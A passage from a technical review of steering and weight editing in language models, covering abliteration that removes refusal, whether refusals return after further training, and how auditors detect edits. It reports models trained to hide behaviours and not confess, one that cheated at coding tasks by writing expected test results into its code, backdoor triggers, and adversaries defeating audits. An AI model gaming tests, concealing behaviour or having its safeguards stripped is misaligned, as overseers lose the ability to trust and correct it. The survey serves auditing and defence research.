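where "base" is the original model, "steer" the edited one and "ft" the edited model after further training. A score of 1 means that the whole effect remains, and 0 means that the model is back where it started. For Llama-3.1-8B after supervised training, the refusal score is $(0.96 - 0.51)/(0.96 - 0.01) = 0.47$.

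On average, supervised training undid 69% of the refusal edit's effect, and reinforcement learning undid 2%. The brevity edit lasted better under supervised training, with an average preservation score of 0.73, and fully survived reinforcement learning. Glass and colleagues attribute this pattern to how strongly the training data counteracted each edit, since OpenOrca contains refusals but little that specifically encourages long answers. This explanation fits the Llama models, whose answers stayed as short or became shorter, but it doesn't explain why SOLAR lost the brevity edit completely.

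The researchers warn against attributing the gap between 69% and 2% to the difference between supervised and reinforcement learning, because the two set-ups used different data and settings. Supervised training, for example, used a step size ten times as large and ran for more than twice as many steps. An edited model also rarely refuses, so reinforcement learning has few refusals to reward, while the supervised data include refusals.

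The same supervised training raised the average refusal rate of the unedited models only from 0.90 to 0.94, so it didn't simply make every model refuse more. SOLAR was an exception, with its unedited version rising from 0.60 to 0.79. Its edited version ended at 0.62, which counts as complete recovery by the formula but is below the 0.79 reached without the edit.

### The edit stayed, but the behaviour came back

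The obvious explanation for the returning refusals is that training put back what the edit had removed. Glass and colleagues tested this with the vector recovery ratio,

$$\rho = \frac{\|d^\top W_{\text{ft}}\| - \|d^\top W_{\text{steer}}\|}{\|d^\top W_{\text{orig}}\| - \|d^\top W_{\text{steer}}\|}$$

which compares the length of the row $d^\top W$ before the edit, after it and after further training. If training restored the row to its full length, $\rho$ would be 1. The average over all 20 runs was 0.004, or 0.4%, and no run reached 2%. Even for the refusal edits after supervised training, where most of the behaviour returned, the average was only 1%.

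A small part of the row's length can return without reversing the edit. In the running example, the original row was $(0.6, 1.6)$ and the edit set it to zero. If training then made it $(0.016, -0.006)$, the new row would be 1% as long as the original, so $\rho$ would be 0.01. But the new row would be at right angles to the original, so training would have reversed none of the edit. Glass and colleagues found something close to this. A second measure, which counts only movement back towards the original weights, averaged 0.09% and never exceeded 0.79%.

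The edit's survival is less surprising than these figures suggest. Further training changed the weights by only about 0.55% of their original size along a typical random direction, and by 1.2% along the edited one. A full projection removes 100% along its direction, so an update this small could not have put back much of what was removed. The experiment does show that an update this small can restore refusals when it doesn't have to go through the edited direction.

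Glass and colleagues didn't trace how the refusals returned. They suspect that the models came to rely on other directions, in which case removing the original direction again wouldn't remove the new refusals. They measured only the attention and MLP output matrices, so changes elsewhere may also have contributed. Finding an edit intact in the weights doesn't prove that the model still behaves as edited. Glass and colleagues recommend retesting the behaviour after any further training.

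They prefer hooks where available, because one can compute a new vector after further training. The vector still needs recomputing, since that training can change how later layers respond to the old one. Separate LoRAs have the same problem, and *ReLoRA* (2026) describes a method for realigning an existing LoRA when its base model changes. Compressing a model can also alter an edit without any training, as with the merged Nemotron weights, but Glass and colleagues didn't test this.

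### How long does fine-tuned behaviour last?

Glass and colleagues didn't include models that had learned to be brief, or to stop refusing, through training alone, so their results can't show whether a weight edit lasts longer than fine-tuning. Fine-tuned behaviour isn't permanent either. Luo and colleagues' models, for example, lost part of what they had learned from supervised fine-tuning when they were trained on later tasks. Further training can also weaken the effects of safety training, even when the new data contain nothing harmful. *Spectral Unforgetting* tries to repair this damage.

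As Section 5 explained, knowledge that fine-tuning seems to have removed can also return. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) considers two explanations for why training on unrelated material can bring it back. The erasure may have been so shallow that almost any small change to the weights disrupts it, or the later training may partly reverse it because the erased knowledge shares features with what the model is learning. To distinguish between them, the paper compares the direction in which the weights move during later training with the direction back to the original model.

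With their second measure, Glass and colleagues made much the same comparison for refusal and found almost no movement back. Their results don't fit a purely random disturbance very well either, since training moved the weights more along the edited direction than along random ones, and refusals returned strongly only when the training examples included refusals. For that edit at least, the content of the later training seems to have mattered more than whether it changed the edited weights.

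## Can an auditor tell what was changed?

Suppose someone publishes a model as a slightly improved version of a known one. To check this description, an auditor has to detect whether anyone changed the model in other ways, identify what those changes do, and predict their side effects. Success at one task doesn't guarantee success at the others. A checksum, a short code computed from a file, will almost certainly differ if even one weight differs, but it doesn't show whether the cause was a removed safeguard or harmless rounding. An auditor who knows which direction someone projected out may still be unable to predict how the model will answer a new kind of request.

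### What the auditor can see

A customer of a hosted model usually sees only its outputs. Anyone who downloads a model has its weights, and may also have access to the original model's weights. Normally, only the company that runs the model can see the serving code, which contains any hooks. The table shows what each kind of access can reveal in simple cases.

| Access | Steering by hook | Abliteration | Full fine-tuning |
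|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Changed behaviour | Changed behaviour | Changed behaviour |
| Edited weights only | Nothing | A direction that the edited matrices can't write along | Sometimes a recognisable pattern |
| Old and new weights | No difference | A rank-one difference in each edited matrix | Differences spread over many matrices |
| Serving code | The hook and its vector | Nothing unusual | Nothing unusual |

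An auditor who sees only outputs can't tell whether a change comes from a hook or the matching weight edit, because both can have the same effect. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) describes them as different threats, since a hook requires control of the running model, while an edit persists in the weights.

A hook leaves the weight file unchanged, so neither a checksum nor a comparison of weights will detect it. But it is easy to document. A vector of 4,096 numbers takes about 8 kilobytes in a 16-bit format, and an operator who publishes it with its layer, strength and token positions gives auditors enough to reproduce the edit. If the operator keeps it secret, an auditor who has the weight file can run the model without the hook and compare its next-token probabilities with those of the hosted version. A clear difference would show that the operator had changed something, but the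 change could be a hidden system prompt instead of a hook.

### Comparing the old weights with the new

Abliteration leaves an unusually clear pattern in the weights. It turns each matrix $W_m$ that writes to the residual stream into $W'_m = W_m - d\,(d^\top W_m)$, so every column of every difference $W'_m - W_m$ is a multiple of the same $d$. An auditor with both versions of the model can subtract their weights, read off the direction, and test whether it separates requests the original model refuses from requests it answers. Full fine-tuning usually changes nearly every matrix, and those changes needn't share a direction.

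After a full projection, the auditor may not need the original model. Since $d^\top W'_m = 0$, the auditor can search for a direction that none of these matrices can write to, which an unedited model is unlikely to have. A partial projection doesn't leave such a direction. Edits to single facts can also be detectable from the new weights alone. Youssef and colleagues distinguished edited weights from unedited ones without seeing the original, and inferred with high accuracy which new answer an edit had inserted.

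Published models vary more than the algebra suggests. Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, therefore combines two measurements. The first is the share of a matrix's change that its largest rank-one piece accounts for,

$$E_1 = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

averaged over several matrices, where $\sigma_i$ is the size of the $i$-th piece. A pure projection gives 1, while a change with pieces of size 3, 1 and 1 gives $9/11$, or about 0.82. The second measurement is how far apart harmful and harmless requests lie along the original model's refusal direction, as a fraction of their distance in the original. It is near 1 for an intact model and falls towards 0 as an edit removes refusal.

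The two measurements have different weaknesses. $E_1$ is high for any low-rank edit, including one that strengthens refusals, while the activation measurement is specific to refusal but covers only one direction. Hurtado tested them on 57 public models whose refusals someone had removed and 37 ordinary fine-tuned or merged models. The chance that a model from the first group scored higher than one from the second was 0.84 with the activation measurement, 0.90 with $E_1$ and 0.95 with their sum.

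The combined audit caught 53 of the 57 models and wrongly flagged about 14% of the others. When Hurtado set the threshold without using the model family being tested, it caught 90% and wrongly flagged 11%. The ordinary models included none that developers had trained to refuse more, so false alarms may be more common in practice. The audit also needs a trustworthy copy of the original, and Hurtado shows that a determined adversary can defeat it. Correctly detecting an edit doesn't establish how the model behaves now, since refusals can return while a projection stays in the weights.

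Fine-tuning is harder to recognise, but its largest weight changes can still be informative. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) take the 20 largest rank-one pieces of the change to each attention and MLP output matrix, each of which has a direction in the residual stream. They record how closely activations line up with these directions on ordinary requests, then flag any request whose activations fall outside the usual range.

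On models with backdoors, where a secret phrase in the prompt makes the model answer harmful requests, the method flagged 93% to 100% of prompts that contained the phrase, with false alarms below 1%. It worked on fully fine-tuned models as well as LoRAs. On three models trained to forget a subject, it flagged between 36% and 95% of requests about that subject. The directions also gave clues to what developers had emphasised when training public models, such as mathematics, emoji, and prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

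Zhong and Raghunathan also tried using the largest pieces of the new weights without the original weights. Detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others. Even with the original weights, this kind of monitoring can catch a backdoor when someone uses it, but it doesn't reveal the secret phrase in advance.

### Reading the training topic from five tokens

When fine-tuning covers a single narrow topic, an auditor can often discover that topic by running both models on unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and recorded activations in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens. For each position $j$, they computed the average difference

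$$\bar\delta_j = \text{mean}\left(h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_j^{\text{original}}\right)$$

They read this vector in two ways. First, they insert it into the model during a prompt that follows a simple pattern of repeated words, so that the model next predicts a word related to the vector. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the predictions included "culinary". Second, they add the vector to the fine-tuned model as a steering vector and see what the model writes. When steered this way and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, a model trained on risky financial advice wrote about high-growth stocks instead.

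Minder and colleagues gave these activation results to an auditing agent based on GPT-5, which could also ask both models five questions. Another language model graded the agent's description of the training from 1 to 5, where a grade of 2 or higher meant the agent had identified at least the broad objective. The agent reached this grade for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models, compared with 39% for an agent that could ask 50 questions but did not have the activation results. Grades of 4 or 5, which required more detail, were given for 30% of the models with the activation results and 1% without them.

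These traces probably arise because all the training examples share a topic. A constant shift towards that topic lowers the loss on every example, and there are no examples on other topics for which it would raise the loss. To test this, Minder and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned model's component along $\bar\delta_j$ with the original model's value. All three models they tested became worse at predicting the training documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary web text. This is the expected result if the shift is a form of overfitting.

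If this explanation is right, more varied training data should leave a weaker trace, and it did. Adding one ordinary document for every ten on the topic weakened the signal considerably. With equal numbers of both, no agent averaged a grade above 2. Chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. In one small Llama model, adding ordinary text also made the model learn the false facts less well, which may explain part of the weaker signal there. Minder and colleagues conclude that narrowly trained research models are unrealistically easy to audit.

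Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, found a way to get more information from models trained on mixed data. They use logits, the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. For each token $v$ and each piece of text $x$, they compute

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{original}}(x)$$

At each position, they list the tokens whose scores increased most, often the top 100, and then count which tokens appear in these lists most often. This can reveal words that fine-tuning made slightly more likely almost everywhere, even if the model would still rarely write them. The method found more relevant words than comparing activations did at every tested mixture of training text and ordinary text, including one with twice as much ordinary text, and it helped an auditing agent more. It needs no access to weights or activations, so it could also detect the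 effect of a hook. But few hosted services provide scores for the whole vocabulary.

In a harder test, the model had learned 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer and had then been trained to hide them. The most frequently boosted tokens included ones related to at least a third of these beliefs. For example, "chocolate" matched a belief that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even where it is inappropriate. However, Kocher and colleagues matched the tokens to a list of beliefs they already had. An auditor without that list would find "chocolate" a useful lead, but "math" or "population" could mean almost anything. The boosted tokens also depended on the choice of text. When they used Spanish or multilingual text, words for colours appeared, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

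Both methods compare a model with its original. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends comparison to models with different architectures. It uses crosscoders, relatives of SAEs that learn features from two models together. This could help when a new model has no direct predecessor. Reading activations isn't always necessary. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that a language model asked to describe the differences did about as well as an SAE-based method, and usually described them at a more general level.

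In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) train an adapter that lets a fine-tuned model describe how it was changed. They train the adapter on many artificial weight changes with known descriptions, then attach it to a new fine-tuned version of the same model. In two early tests, models could report hidden behaviours and summarise what they had learned. An auditor would still have to check these descriptions, because they can be fluent but wrong.

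### Why a good clue may not lead to the answer

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how well an agent can identify a model's hidden behaviour from evidence. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained some on example conversations and others on synthetic documents that described the behaviour, then trained all of them not to confess to it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right.

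With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0% without access to activations or weights. It had another language model write many text openings, which the audited model continued outside its usual chat format. Tools that read or edited activations helped with some models but did worse overall than the best output-only tools. None of these tools compared a model with its original, so the results don't contradict the evidence that activation differences can reveal narrow training.

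How a model was trained affected the agent's success as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents, and 22.2% on the hardest, which were trained on conversations and then trained further with a penalty for confessing. In the hardest group, no tool raised the success rate more than 2.1 percentage points above that of ordinary conversation with the model. An audit method that works on one fine-tuned model may therefore fail on another that has the same behaviour but was trained differently.

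Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce relevant evidence without helping the agent. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, and sometimes the tool was misleading. A steering vector meant to make models more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%, because steered models often reported faults they didn't have and the agent investigated those instead. In other cases the agent had good evidence but failed to form the right hypothesis. A stronger agent might do better at this, so the success rates depend on the agent as well as the tools.

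### Does a readable label make an edit auditable?

An auditor might read in the record of an SAE edit that someone set a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature to ten times its maximum. This is easier to understand than a list of 4,096 numbers, but the label only summarises where the feature is active. *AxBench* showed that a feature that reliably detects a subject may not make the model write about it.

Jørgensen and Hansen got better steering with people's own tags, partly because the labels were better and partly because they chose better features. Their selected features steered better than random ones even when both kept their public labels. But an auditor can't choose the feature and has to assess whichever one the developer edited.

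*AuditBench* found that SAEs provided little benefit overall, although their feature labels sometimes helped. On one of the models with a hidden scepticism about AI regulation, the agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs without an SAE and in 8 of 16 with one, because features related to regulation led it to ask about the subject. On a model that cheated at programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code, the SAE showed features for competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

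The SAE also needs checking, because Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, found that tampering with an SAE can change the behaviour of an otherwise unmodified language model. A useful record would therefore include the exact version of the SAE, the direction added and its size, which are enough to reproduce the edit whether or not the label is right. Predicting the edit's side effects requires separate tests or forecasts like those of Ong and colleagues.

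Labels on whole models can be just as imprecise. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) compared two public models, both labeled "abliterated", and found that their makers had used different procedures. The refusal direction had also shifted by different amounts, with a cosine similarity to the original of 0.55 in one model and 0.83 in the other.

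### Can a model detect that someone is steering it?

A steered model processes the added vector along with everything else in its residual stream, so it could in principle report that it is being steered. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to do this. They built difference-of-means vectors for 500 concepts, added one to the residual stream at a single token, and trained a LoRA to make the model say that it detected a concept and name it. A quarter of the detection examples paired a vector with a prompt that suggested a different concept, and another quarter used random noise or no vector. Half of all the training data was ordinary instructions, included to preserve the models' other abilities.

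After training, the best model, Qwen2.5-32B, detected 95.5% of the steering vectors for 121 new concepts and named 71.2% of the concepts. The weakest, Llama-3-8B, detected 43.3%. Before training, none of the seven models detected more than 8.1%. In the main test, no model reported steering when there was none, but a separate test on Gemma-2-9B produced false alarms in 4% to 6% of cases, so the true false-alarm rate is probably above zero. Detection also depended on steering strength, with Gemma detecting almost nothing at the lowest setting and over 90% at four times that strength.

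The models had learned to detect vectors similar to the ones used in training, rather than steering in general. Fonseca Rivera and Africa built vectors for the same concepts with other methods and scaled them to the same length. When the new vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.86 to the training vectors, Gemma detected 91% of them. At 0.70 it detected 64%, and at 0.29 only 1% to 3%. So if an auditor doesn't know how someone might have built a steering vector, a model's report that it isn't being steered is weak evidence.

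Models may have some of this ability without special training, but refusal can affect whether they report what they detect. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), partly removing the refusal direction made five models better at distinguishing prompts with an added concept from prompts without one. Removing a random direction mostly didn't help. The study measured how strongly each model favoured "yes" over "no", so the models' answers changed, but what they could detect may not have. Either way, an edit aimed at refusals can change the result of an audit that relies on the model's own reports.

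Training models to detect steering didn't help them resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five models towards particular wrong answers on factual questions. In every model, the steering succeeded more often after detection training, by 4 to 25 percentage points. This is partly because strong steering often made the models write nonsense before this training, whereas afterwards they stayed fluent and gave the intended wrong answer.

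Detection training also damaged the models when nobody was steering them. Gemma's score fell from 73.9% to 51.1% on MMLU and from 82.8% to 13.0% on GSM8K, though the Qwen models lost less. Reducing the LoRA's strength by a tenth recovered some of Gemma's losses without reducing detection. The training also made Qwen2.5-32B less safe. Without steering, it complied with 1% of harmful requests before the training and 23% after it, which Fonseca Rivera and Africa attribute to the fine-tuning itself. A developer who adds this kind of detector therefore has to audit the model again.
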